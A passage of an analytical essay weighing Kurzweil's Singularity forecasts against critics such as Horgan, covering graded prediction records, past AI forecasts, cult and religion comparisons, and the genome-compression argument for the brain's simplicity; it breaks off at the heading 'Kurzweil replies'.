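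Lateness explains little of the gap between the 86 percent Kurzweil gave his predictions for 2009 and the 42 percent the volunteers gave them. He called 12 predictions "essentially correct", meaning a few years late, and without them his figure would still be 78 percent. Armstrong also allowed for lateness by telling his volunteers to accept anything that had come true by 2011.

Most of the gap seems to come from different readings of ordinary words. Armstrong told volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt to an ambiguous statement, and to ask what a reader in 1999 would have expected from it and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. Kurzweil tends to ask whether anything exists that fits the words. He marks correct his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" because people clip iPods to their sleeves and can buy a jacket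 with 18 pockets for gadgets. For his prediction that people would typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, he counts the printer on the desk and suggests counting each core of a processor separately. He also marks as essentially correct his prediction that many flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller, citing prototypes and a surveillance drone with a wingspan of 4.5 feet.

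Kurzweil complains, with some justice, that critics pick out his failures. When a blogger listed seven, Kurzweil answered that the book contained 108 predictions for 2009, of which 102 were correct or essentially correct. He later raised his count of the predictions to 147. Armstrong's method avoids this problem by covering the whole list. The volunteers could still have been wrong about the facts, for example by not knowing that a product was already on sale.

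It is hard to judge how good 42 percent is. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment", and that even 30 percent was much better than chance because many of the statements were so specific. But he admitted in the discussion under his post that he had no decent way to calculate what chance would give. His rules did not penalise obvious predictions, so some of the hits were easy. Nobody asked other well-informed people in 1999 to judge the same list in advance, so nobody knows whether Kurzweil did better than they would have.

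The journalist John Rennie also doubts the predictions that were counted as correct. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he discusses Kurzweil's celebrated forecast, from his 1990 book, that ordinary people would use computer networks for everyday tasks. The French were already doing this by 1987, using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers on the state-backed Minitel service.

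Some of Kurzweil's defenders think he is right about what will happen but too early, perhaps by ten years or perhaps because everything takes twice as long as he expects. If everything takes twice as long, the Singularity he forecast in 2005 for 2045 would move to 2085. These theories are hard to test because a prediction that a technology will become common usually stays true once it has come true, so almost any list of such predictions will score better as the years pass. Two of his predictions for 2019, that most teaching and most meetings would happen remotely, arguably came true a year late because of a pandemic, which was not part of his reasoning.

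### Did he do better on computing than on medicine?

Horgan's objections were about medicine and the brain, so it would matter a great deal if the accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions differed by field. Armstrong's summaries don't compare fields, and *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores* lists the volunteers' average mark for each 2019 statement without grouping the statements by field.

Kurzweil's own marks for his predictions about computers and about health differ only slightly. He rates six of his first eight predictions about computers as correct and two as essentially correct, and five of his first seven about health as correct and two as partially correct. If the two partially correct predictions were distributed at random among the fifteen, both would be about health one time in five. Both also concern software, as he had predicted that doctors would routinely rely on diagnostic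 programs and medical databases.

His mark for the most biological of the seven predictions looks generous. He had predicted that bioengineered treatments would reduce the toll from cancer and heart disease, and he cites a fall in US cancer deaths from 200.7 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 178.2 in 2007. But he names better imaging as a major reason for the fall and says the effects of the new gene-based drugs would appear only in later statistics, so these figures can't confirm his prediction.

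Rennie found a passage on cancer that would be almost impossible to judge right or wrong. In the main text of the 1999 book, Kurzweil suggests only that drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply would help to reduce cancer. In a playful dialogue elsewhere in the book, a woman from the future tells him that most cancers are no longer a major killer because of bioengineered treatments, particularly these drugs. He replies that he was not willing to predict this.

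The predictions for 2019 contain much clearer misses in both fields. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares Kurzweil's forecast of a life expectancy above 100 with the actual US figure of 78.9. It also checks his forecast that a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 money would perform 20 million billion calculations per second. An Apple iMac Pro costing more than $10,000 managed about 11 trillion, less than a thousandth as many. Kurzweil had also expected carbon nanotube computer circuits to be common, but manufacturers still use silicon. In Armstrong's 2020 exercise, the volunteers unanimously marked five statements false, all about lifelike virtual reality and artificial touch.

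His software predictions did better. A commenter on Armstrong's 2013 post, who had graded Kurzweil's earlier forecasts, pointed to speech recognition, live translation and the wide use of neural networks, several of which came true only in the few years before 2019. The commenter thought Kurzweil overestimates changes in hardware and biology but is much better at predicting software. This view fits the examples better than a simple contrast between computing and medicine, but it is one reader's impression, and nobody has tested it by counting correct predictions.

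### Old forecasts of human-level AI

Many people predicted dates for intelligent machines before Kurzweil did. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources, including several by I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he predicted that machines would lead an explosive development in science in 1978. In his best-known paper, he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates passed without such a machine. But Good gave the twentieth-century forecast only better than even odds, and a forecaster who gives such odds correctly will still be wrong quite often.

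Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the human champion in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. Kurzweil came much closer, predicting in the 1980s that it would happen by 1998. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon also expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, including some manual work and face-to-face services, so he may not have meant machines with fully human intelligence. Even so, no machine in 1980 could do most human work.

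Not everyone was so hopeful. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 percent thought human-level machines were more than fifty years away. Also, not all the notorious forecasts are genuine. A 1970 article in Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it.

Armstrong and Sotala studied whether forecasts like these follow a pattern. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with superhuman AI, had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 percent chance.

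The predicted dates were often fifty years or more apart. Still, 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, which gives some support to the old joke that it is always twenty years away. Sotala and Armstrong also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions with enough information fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

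Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", and they agreed with her. Good and Kurzweil had each been counted as both an expert and a non-expert.

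Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Researchers working specifically on general AI placed its arrival 10 to 25 years ahead in 54 percent of their predictions, compared with 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. The numbers of people are small. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the data, only 13 general-AI researchers and 16 other AI researchers had made predictions since 2000, with median dates of 2033 and 2051 respectively.

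This doesn't establish which group is more accurate, since most of the dates were still in the future. Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions looked much like the rest. But only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed, so the failures include no long-range forecasts made shortly before then. *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts, judges AI forecasts less reliable than many other kinds but still potentially fairly informative. It expects published dates to be somewhat too early, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and exciting predictions are more likely to be published.

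The joke about twenty years doesn't fit Kurzweil very well, because he has stuck to 2029 as his date for human-level machines since at least 2002, when it was 27 years away. Good kept changing his dates as they approached.

### The sceptics' record

Horgan is harder to score than Kurzweil because his attacks on the Singularity in 2008 and 2010 contained no dates or measurable thresholds. He expected medicine and brain science to keep disappointing people. In 2025 he judged that they had, but he was assessing his own prediction, as Kurzweil did, and "breakthrough" is at least as open to interpretation as "commonly". His forecast that the AI bubble will burst has no date either.

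Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves were more specific in a 2011 MIT Technology Review article that Wladawsky-Berger (2015) calls the most thoughtful counter-argument he has seen. They did not expect the Singularity by 2045, and they thought people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether it was near. The first forecast cannot be confirmed until 2045 and the second until the end of the century, though a Singularity before 2045 would refute both.

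According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the article argued that AI research was far from building the equivalent of a brain from scratch and was unlikely to speed up much. AI has since improved far faster than that, so this supporting claim has already failed. AI Impacts had earlier noted that the article offered too little evidence about rates of progress to settle the matter.

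Simply counting correct predictions would favour the sceptics. Anyone who predicts each January that superhuman AI won't arrive that year will be right every year until it does, but will have given no warning. Someone who bet every year from 1957 that a computer wouldn't become chess champion would have won 40 times before losing in 1997. It would be fairer to require sceptics to say when they do expect something to happen.

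On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated technology forecasts, which he scores publicly in *Predictions scorecard* as their dates arrive. Some say "no earlier than" a date, others say "by" a date, and a few say both, so he can be wrong in either direction. For the developments he doubted most, he wrote "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049.

### The dates still open

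*Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019) quotes Vinge's 1993 prediction that superhuman intelligence would come "within 30 years". That deadline passed unmet in 2023, but his outer limit of 2030 is still ahead, as are all three of Kurzweil's main dates.

Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, under detailed rules the two men negotiated. In the test, judges exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil has already explained why he might not regard losing the bet as a failed forecast. In a film he made, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033, and he argues that his vision would still be "essentially correct" because his critics expect it to take centuries or never happen. That would be a fair reply to someone who had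 said "never", but Kapor bet only against 2029. Kurzweil also expected the winning machine to come from reverse-engineering the brain, so a machine built in another way would win him the bet without confirming that part of his forecast.

Kurzweil predicts longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s. National life tables could test this. For the prediction to hold, 61-year-olds would need to have at least as many years left, on average, as 60-year-olds had the year before. If no country's tables show this by about 2035, the prediction will have failed. By Kurzweil's own figures, life expectancy rose from 37 to nearly 80 over two centuries, or about a fifth of a year per year. Escape velocity requires a yearly gain much closer to a full year.

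Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 is the hardest to judge. Wladawsky-Berger quotes him as saying that machine intelligence will then be "infinitely more powerful than all human intelligence combined", which nobody knows how to measure. His forecast that people will merge with machines is easier to check. If people without implants are still directing research in 2045, and can still explain what the machines have discovered, it will be reasonable to consider that forecast wrong.

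## Is belief in the Singularity cult-like, and would that make the forecast false?

Horgan's word "cult" bundles together at least three claims about people who believe in the Singularity:

- Their organisation resembles a cult's, with a leader who controls members and cuts them off from outsiders.
- Their belief meets religious needs by promising salvation, immortality and an approaching end to the present age.
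- They hold the belief regardless of the evidence.

Each claim can be true without the others. A leader can bully a group without promising its members eternal life, and someone who belongs to no group can keep believing a theory long after the evidence has refuted it.

### What scholars mean by a cult

Sociologists of religion once used "cult" as a neutral technical term, alongside "church", "sect" and "denomination". Barker (2014) explains in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* that the word now suggests a dangerous pseudo-religion that brainwashes recruits and may end in mass suicide. That makes it a poor research term, because a study of whether a group abuses its members can't start from a definition that assumes it does. Since the 1970s, many scholars have therefore preferred "new religious movement". Barker applies the term to religions whose members are mostly converts rather than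 people born into the faith. She counts as religious whatever offers answers to ultimate questions, such as what happens at death, so her definition can include the Raelians, who call their movement an atheistic religion.

She thinks these movements vary too much to generalise about safely, but suggests some features to look for. Converts tend to be more zealous than people raised in a faith, and are often unrepresentative of the general population. Many movements have a charismatic founder who answers to nobody. Members may draw sharp lines between "them and us", and outsiders tend to distrust them. The popular idea of irresistible brainwashing has little support. The Conversation's *Why the label cult gets in the way of understanding new religions* cites Barker's research on the Unification Church, or "Moonies", which isolated newcomers and gave them a great deal of attention but still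 recruited very few of them.

People who try to help former members need a more direct guide to harm. Janja Lalich's *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups* lists fifteen patterns, including punishing doubt, dictating whom members may marry, requiring them to cut ties with their families, and making them afraid to leave. Lalich warns that the list is not a "cult scale" and that groups range from fairly benign to dangerous. Erraticus' *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* (2018) recommends the term "cult-like behavior", which can apply to college fraternities and sales teams as well as religions. This term suits the Singularity better than a verdict on the whole movement, since most people who believe in it don't belong to a common organisation.

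### Who controls whom?

Few of Lalich's patterns of control fit the wider public of believers. Kurzweil's readers and customers don't need his permission to marry or change jobs, and most have presumably never met him. The organisers of the 2008 Singularity Summit let Horgan attack the idea in front of an audience he remembers as hundreds of true believers. Yudkowsky, whose following in some circles is at least as strong as Kurzweil's, openly rejects parts of Kurzweil's forecast.

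Other patterns on Lalich's list fit better, including elitism, a mission to save humanity and a preoccupation with money. Singularity University, with its expensive courses, arguably had some of each, as do many business schools. Saenz, who defended the forecast against Horgan in 2010, also warned fellow enthusiasts about a cult of personality.

Recent critics use "cult" differently. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes a "cult of AI" among billionaires who expect to create superhuman machines, merge with them and upload their own minds. She notes that SpaceX relied heavily on the promise of such machines when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. She is concerned that these men use their power to weaken democratic institutions and want a world that does not need other people's work.

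In Maréchal's account, the believers run the companies and everyone else bears the harm. This is almost the reverse of the usual worry about cults, that a leader exploits the believers. She also adopts the label TESCREAL, which the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, the belief that technology can overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. The label highlights the ideas and people these movements share. But it groups people racing to build superhuman AI with people who expect it to kill everyone, and the two groups want opposite things from governments.

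The astrophysicist Adam Becker makes a related case in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. Horgan praises it for examining whether superintelligence, immortality and space colonies are feasible and why rich men want them. In a talk, Becker played a clip of Jeff Bezos arguing that people who stay on Earth will have to limit their population and energy use. Horgan concludes that the Singularity cult is a mutant form of capitalism whose leaders want more brains, territory and life as well as money. Becker also attacks longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the trillions of people who might live in the distant future. Horgan thinks longtermism lets believers in the Singularity present greed as altruism.

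Becker's questions about feasibility bear on the forecast, but those about desire mostly don't. In another of his clips, Sam Altman predicts that a really powerful superintelligence would deal with climate change fairly easily. Horgan objects that AI's data centres are making climate change worse. Both men could be right, because Horgan is describing AI's current effects and Altman is describing what a future machine could do.

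### The Zizians

Some small groups among people who expect superhuman AI have behaved much more like cults. The best-documented examples come from the rationalists, a community that formed around Yudkowsky's online essays about clear thinking. Many rationalists believe that AI as capable as people will arrive very soon and will cause human extinction unless a heroic effort prevents it. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan, who is a rationalist, counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Brennan interviewed ten people with links to such groups, including former partners and friends. That closeness probably made them more candid, but it may also have made Brennan kinder to the community as a whole.

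The most notorious group is the Zizians, a loose set of vegan anarchist transhumanists. Brennan connects them with six violent deaths and describes the stabbing of a landlord with a katana and a shoot-out with police. Brennan thinks the Zizians' doctrine was the main cause of the violence, whereas academics often treat an abusive group's doctrines as secondary to isolation, threats and lack of sleep. For years the Zizians had argued for an obscure version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, under which they should always escalate when threatened. A man accused of murdering the main witness against several of them seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog. Brennan admits that any account of the Zizians is speculative, since they have no former members to interview.

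The case does reveal a danger in the surrounding culture. Rationalists admire people who "take ideas seriously" and act on their conclusions even when this means breaking the rules, so a bad argument can lead someone to commit a crime. Belief in an approaching catastrophe increases this danger, because the thought that humanity is about to die out can make an ordinary job seem pointless and almost any sacrifice seem justified.

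But no forecast about AI implies that people should attack their landlords, and others who believed the same forecast have lived very differently. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, a shared home for young rationalists. He believed that the whole future depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program, so he did, and his life improved. At Leverage Research, an organisation with rationalist links, groups with practical projects, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, while others held very long sessions about one another's psychology, and some staff came to believe in demons.

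Brennan describes the wider community as remarkably functional, with social events such as barbecues more common than coercion. Nobody knows how its rate of violence compares with that of other young, idealistic subcultures, because Brennan doesn't say how many members it has and there is no matched group to compare it with.

### The parallel with religion

The case that the Singularity meets religious needs is much stronger. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) compares ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies of the end of the world with popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and calls the modern version "Apocalyptic AI".

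| Ancient Jewish and Christian prophecy | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Good people suffer under the forces of evil | Minds suffer in bodies that learn slowly, forget and die |
| God will soon defeat evil, as he has planned | Evolution and technology will soon, and inevitably, remove these limits |
| The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | People upload their minds into machines |
| They live for ever in a purified kingdom | They live for ever, eventually in cyberspace |
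| The dead rise | Computers recreate the dead as near-perfect replicas |

Almost all these authors reject the God of the Bible, but Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and referred to the need for a new religion. Geraci thinks such writers have inherited their themes from the culture around them. He offers a comparison with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals for the arrival of early factory robots and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Japan's religions seem to have encouraged people to welcome robots into their existing world, with no need for an apocalypse.

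The parallel with religion is closest for uploading and weakest for superhuman machines. I. J. Good's argument that a clever machine could design a cleverer one involves no salvation or afterlife. Even some of the writers Geraci discusses fit the parallel imperfectly. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Geraci and Robinson note that Noreen Herzfeld, who studies religion and technology, found advocates of a posthuman future at odds with most Christian promises of transcendence.

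Geraci doesn't present any of this as a refutation. He wants people to debate the religious content openly because it influences which research gets funded. He thinks this matters whether or not the predictions are accurate.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence is more hostile. In *Future of AI 5*, a 2016 blog post, he describes "Singularism" as a faith with its own day of judgement, after which humanity will either inherit the galaxy or be killed by robots. He complains that this drama distracts people from how companies use data. He cites the AI company DeepMind, which had obtained 1.6 million patients' records from a London hospital trust without consulting the patients.

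Lawrence's comparison has become more awkward now that many believers fear the Singularity instead of hoping for it. If paradise and extinction both count as religious themes, almost any forecast of enormous change will look religious, so the resemblance does little to distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. Predictions of nuclear war also describe an approaching end of the world, but they are based on weapons that exist.

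### Does the belief rest on faith?

Fideism is the view that people should believe certain things without evidence, or even against it. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, accuse believers of exactly this. They discuss claims that are both weighty and unseen, such as religious doctrines or the arrival of the Singularity within a century. Their argument has four steps:

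1. Belief in such a claim can rest on deductive argument, on direct perception or on faith.
2. The abstract arguments for the Singularity fail.
3. Direct perception counts against it, because a sharp toddler is far better at conversation than any computer.
4. So people who believe in the Singularity believe on faith.

Step 1 leaves no obvious place for ordinary forecasting. A doctor can't prove or see in advance that a patient will recover, but can reasonably expect it based on earlier patients. Kurzweil offers his graphs as evidence of this kind. They may be bad evidence, but relying on bad evidence is different from choosing to believe without any. Commenters in a LessWrong discussion, *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, similarly objected that people who offer arguments aren't fideists, and that a critic who can refute those arguments should do so.

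Later events have weakened step 3 more than the other steps. Chatbots now converse fluently on almost any subject, so the toddler example no longer counts against the forecast, although their fluency doesn't establish that a Singularity is coming.

Some believers may still deserve to be called cult-like. Kurzweil grades his own predictions leniently, so he will probably be slow to admit a mistake. But he has published dates and figures that other people can use to check his predictions.

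### Would a religious motive make the forecast false?

Even if every believer longed to escape death, that would not make the forecast false. To conclude that it did would be the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. A man who is terrified of cancer may find an imaginary lump every month and still find a tumour one day, so his doctor has to examine each lump he reports.

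Horgan traced belief in the Singularity to a "yearning for transcendence". Messerly (2016), in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, replies that something people want to be true can turn out to be true. He also argues that religious hopes of immortality rest on yearning alone, whereas technological hopes rest on science. Many theologians would reject his description of religion. Even Bringsjord and Bringsjord name Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz as religious believers who thought little of faith without reasons. A basis in science is also a low standard, since fusion power meets it and was on Horgan's list of disappointments. Messerly calls the Singularity science fiction for now, though not pseudoscience.

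Motive matters more when readers have to rely on a forecaster's judgement, for instance about which data to plot or how to count a borderline case. Kurzweil was 77 in October 2025, so he will be in his eighties when he expects longevity escape velocity. Someone who badly wants to survive has a reason to prefer the early 2030s to 2060. Armstrong and Sotala found no such bias among AI forecasters in general, but they weren't studying forecasts about medicine, and one man can differ from the average. Kurzweil's motive is a good reason to look for estimates from people with less at stake. It will matter less as new life tables are published, because those don't depend on what he hopes.

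A group's bad behaviour is also a poor guide to whether its central idea is true. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, Yudkowsky (2007) discusses a report that Wikipedia's top administrators had become obsessed with banning their critics. He warns readers not to blame this on a moral flaw peculiar to people who want to organise the world's knowledge. According to a later summary of the post, neither a good idea nor a commitment to being rational protects a group from becoming a cult, so its members have to work to prevent it. Yudkowsky has also mocked people who learn that cults deprive members of sleep and relax because their own group doesn't, since a group can lack a typical feature of cults and still be one.

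His essays drew the rationalists together, so he has a motive for saying that good causes can attract cultish followers. But a reader can check the argument without trusting him. An encyclopedia's articles can be accurate even if its administrators behave like a sect. Similarly, the Zizians' crimes are poor evidence about how fast AI will improve.

### What happens when a date passes?

How people react when a predicted date passes without the event is a better test of whether they hold a belief regardless of the evidence. Until recently, the standard account of this reaction came from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers had secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a great flood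 would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first.

No saucers came. According to the book, Martin then received a message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light, and followers who had avoided publicity began to seek it. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. People who have given up a great deal for a belief can reduce this discomfort by persuading others to share the belief. The book's account became a stock explanation of why religions survive failed prophecies.

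In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly compared this story with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with magazines of the time. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Martin's follower Charles Laughead published her prophecy in a UFO magazine, and the researchers recorded in their own notes that members pressed teenage visitors to accept that they were among the elect.

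The researchers also helped produce the events they reported. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority called "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and gave an emotional speech about refusing to doubt. Riecken then returned and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message that became the book's climax. Other observers invented mystical dreams and psychic messages. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group.

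Afterwards the group broke up. Martin soon told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Thomas Kelly searched the 24 volumes of her teachings that later followers compiled and found no defence of the flood prophecy. He concludes that Festinger's team deliberately misrepresented the case. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, pointed out that, if Kelly is right, the team itself reacted to a failed prediction by recruiting more people to its theory.

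Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment. He told The Debrief that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the prophecy failed, and that flaws in this study do little to weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance. Kelly accepts that they went on believing in extraterrestrials, but argues that they dropped the specific prophecy, which the book claimed they had kept.

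Contrary to the original story, studies of Pentecostals in the 1960s and a Baha'i group in the 1980s found no surge of recruitment after a predicted apocalypse didn't happen, and the Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023), Thomas Kelly disputes the broader view that religious groups generally survive such failures. He argues that surviving groups are easier to study. One influential review gave five examples of survival, but by his account two fell apart at once, a third lost many members, and nobody can establish what happened to a fourth.

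According to Barker, groups that do carry on may recalculate the date, claim that the event took place invisibly in the spirit world, or explain that it would have happened if people had acted differently. Kurzweil's generous readings of his smaller misses resemble the claim of an invisible event. Good kept recalculating his date, although a new date can also be an honest response to new information. Checking whether dates ever move closer helps distinguish the two. A prophet whose deadline has passed can only move it later, whereas the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed moved their forecast earlier after rapid progress in the technology.

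The larger test for Kurzweil's followers begins in 2029. If human-level machines have not arrived by then, believers could reasonably drop the date and still expect them later. It would be more worrying if their predictions became vaguer while they stayed just as certain. Barker notes that the Jehovah's Witnesses have made no specific predictions since 1975, which spares them further disappointments but also leaves outsiders with nothing to check.

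## Does the small size of the genome show that the brain is simple enough to copy?

Horgan's case against the Singularity relies on the complexity that geneticists and neuroscientists keep finding. Kurzweil's most direct answer is a calculation based on the size of the genome. A brain grows from a single cell, and the DNA in that cell holds less data than a high-definition film. He concludes that the brain's design is much simpler than the finished organ looks, and simple enough for engineers to work out.

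### Kurzweil's calculation

DNA is a chain of four chemical units, called bases and written A, C, G and T. Picking one of four takes two bits, and eight bits make a byte. Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reported Kurzweil's steps after he spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010:

1. The design of the brain is in the genome.
2. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, which is about 800 million bytes.
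3. Lossless compression shrinks this to about 50 million bytes.
4. About half of that is for the brain, which comes to 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

Six billion bits are 750 million bytes, but the rounding is harmless. Lossless compression rewrites a file in a shorter form from which a computer can restore every character, as a zip program does. Step 4 allows 25 bytes per line, which is reasonable for uncompressed code. Because code compresses well, 25 million *compressed* bytes would correspond to several million lines. Kurzweil did not explain how he derived the brain's half share. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski of the Salk Institute nevertheless agreed that about a million lines might be enough.

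Kurzweil compares this figure with the information in a mature brain. In a lecture, he estimated that recording the state of such a brain, with its hundred trillion or so connections, would take thousands of trillions of bytes (Kurzweil, 2007). If the total is 5,000 trillion, dividing it by 50 million gives a ratio of 100 million. The blogger Al Fin (2008), in *The Post-Humans Among Us*, quotes Kurzweil's claim in the New York Times that the brain's design is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears".

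Kurzweil's favourite illustration is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape that a computer draws by repeating one short formula. A detailed picture of it could fill billions of bytes, but he counts the design as six letters long. He similarly describes the cerebellum, which helps people learn skills such as catching a ball. He says the genome specifies it in a few tens of thousands of bytes, as one module with four types of neuron, repeated ten billion times with some random variation.

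### How far does the genome really compress?

Compression researchers have tested step 3 thoroughly. In *JARVIS2*, Pratas and Pinho compressed a complete human sequence of 3,117,292,120 bases, which takes about 779 million bytes at two bits per base. The general-purpose tool gzip couldn't get below that size, and two others, bzip2 and lzma, needed at least 1.658 bits per base, or about 646 million bytes. Pratas and Pinho's own program, designed for DNA, reached 1.395 bits per base.

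Sousa, Pinho and Pratas (2024), in *JARVIS3*, improved on this slightly by compressing the same genome to about 539 million bytes, the best result at the time. That saves 31 percent, while Kurzweil's step requires 94 percent, and the result is almost eleven times his figure. Newer methods haven't closed the gap. *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* describes a language model that predicts DNA instead of words and reaches 1.47 bits per base, or about 573 million bytes. A strict count would add the size of the model. Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, in *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026), a contest for general-purpose compressors, found that the best program they tested on a large sample of human DNA still needed 1.847 bits per symbol.

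Kurzweil expected the genome to compress well because it contains many repeats. His example in the lecture was Alu, a sequence that he said occurs 300,000 times. But an Alu element is about 300 bases long, so that many copies would make up only 3 percent of the genome. Geneticists now count more than a million copies, which make up about a tenth of the genome. The copies have also mutated separately for millions of years, and a lossless compressor has to record every difference.

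These results are only upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter version doesn't exist. But JARVIS3 beat the previous record by about 4 million bytes, and Kurzweil's figure is nearly 490 million bytes smaller than the new record.

### Counting only the DNA that matters

Evolutionary evidence also gives a small number. Harmful mutations tend to disappear because their carriers leave fewer descendants, so DNA that matters to survival changes more slowly than the rest. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, compared pairs of mammal genomes, looking for long stretches without insertions or deletions. They estimated that natural selection is preserving 8.2 percent of the human genome, or between 220 and 286 million bases. At two bits each, those bases take up 55 to 72 million bytes before any compression, close to Kurzweil's 50 million.

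*Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) describes a newer estimate, based on 240 mammal species, that is a third higher. It puts the constrained share of the genome at no less than 332 million bases, or 83 million bytes.

The table applies Kurzweil's remaining assumptions, half for the brain and 25 bytes per line, to each count.

| What to count | Whole genome, million bytes | Brain's half, million bytes | Million lines of code |
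|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's compressed genome | 50 | 25 | 1 |
| Constrained DNA, Rands and colleagues | 63 | 32 | 1.3 |
| Constrained DNA, newer estimate | 83 | 42 | 1.7 |
| Best lossless compression | 539 | 270 | 11 |
| No compression | 779 | 390 | 16 |

Counting only constrained DNA therefore gives a figure close to Kurzweil's, but it doesn't support his reasoning. He relied on lossless compression, which keeps all the information in a file, whereas this count discards about 90 percent of the genome. He also said in his lecture that his total included the "so called junk", which he considered useful because it affects which genes are active. Nobody could yet write out the shortened genome. According to Ponting, the 240-species comparison could identify only about a third of the constrained bases individually, and half of those have no known function.

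The error in step 3 only slightly weakens the wider argument. At 539 million bytes instead of 50 million, the genome would still be about 9 million times smaller than Kurzweil's record of a mature brain. The argument depends much more on step 1, the claim that the design of the brain is in the genome.

### Myers objects

Within days, PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, called step 1 "utterly false" in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He describes the genome as a collection of molecular tools with some conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings. The brain then develops through interactions among huge numbers of cells, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of these interactions. Myers compares the genome to data and the organism's development to the program.

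One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a small protein active in the brain. It is a chain of 184 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and he calculated that Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes. This is a little unfair, because three bases specify each amino acid, so the sequence takes 138 bytes, and Kurzweil expected to save space mainly on repeated DNA elsewhere. But what RHEB does can't be read from those 138 bytes either. Biologists learned by experiment that it activates one group of proteins that controls growth and inhibits a related group. Myers argued that a brain simulator would need such facts about every protein involved.

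Myers also complained that nobody could predict how a protein folds from its sequence. AlphaFold2 has since largely solved this problem for single proteins, though it learned from structures that biologists had already worked out. Knowing a protein's shape also falls far short of knowing everything it does. Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive a complete description of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence.

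### Kurzweil replies

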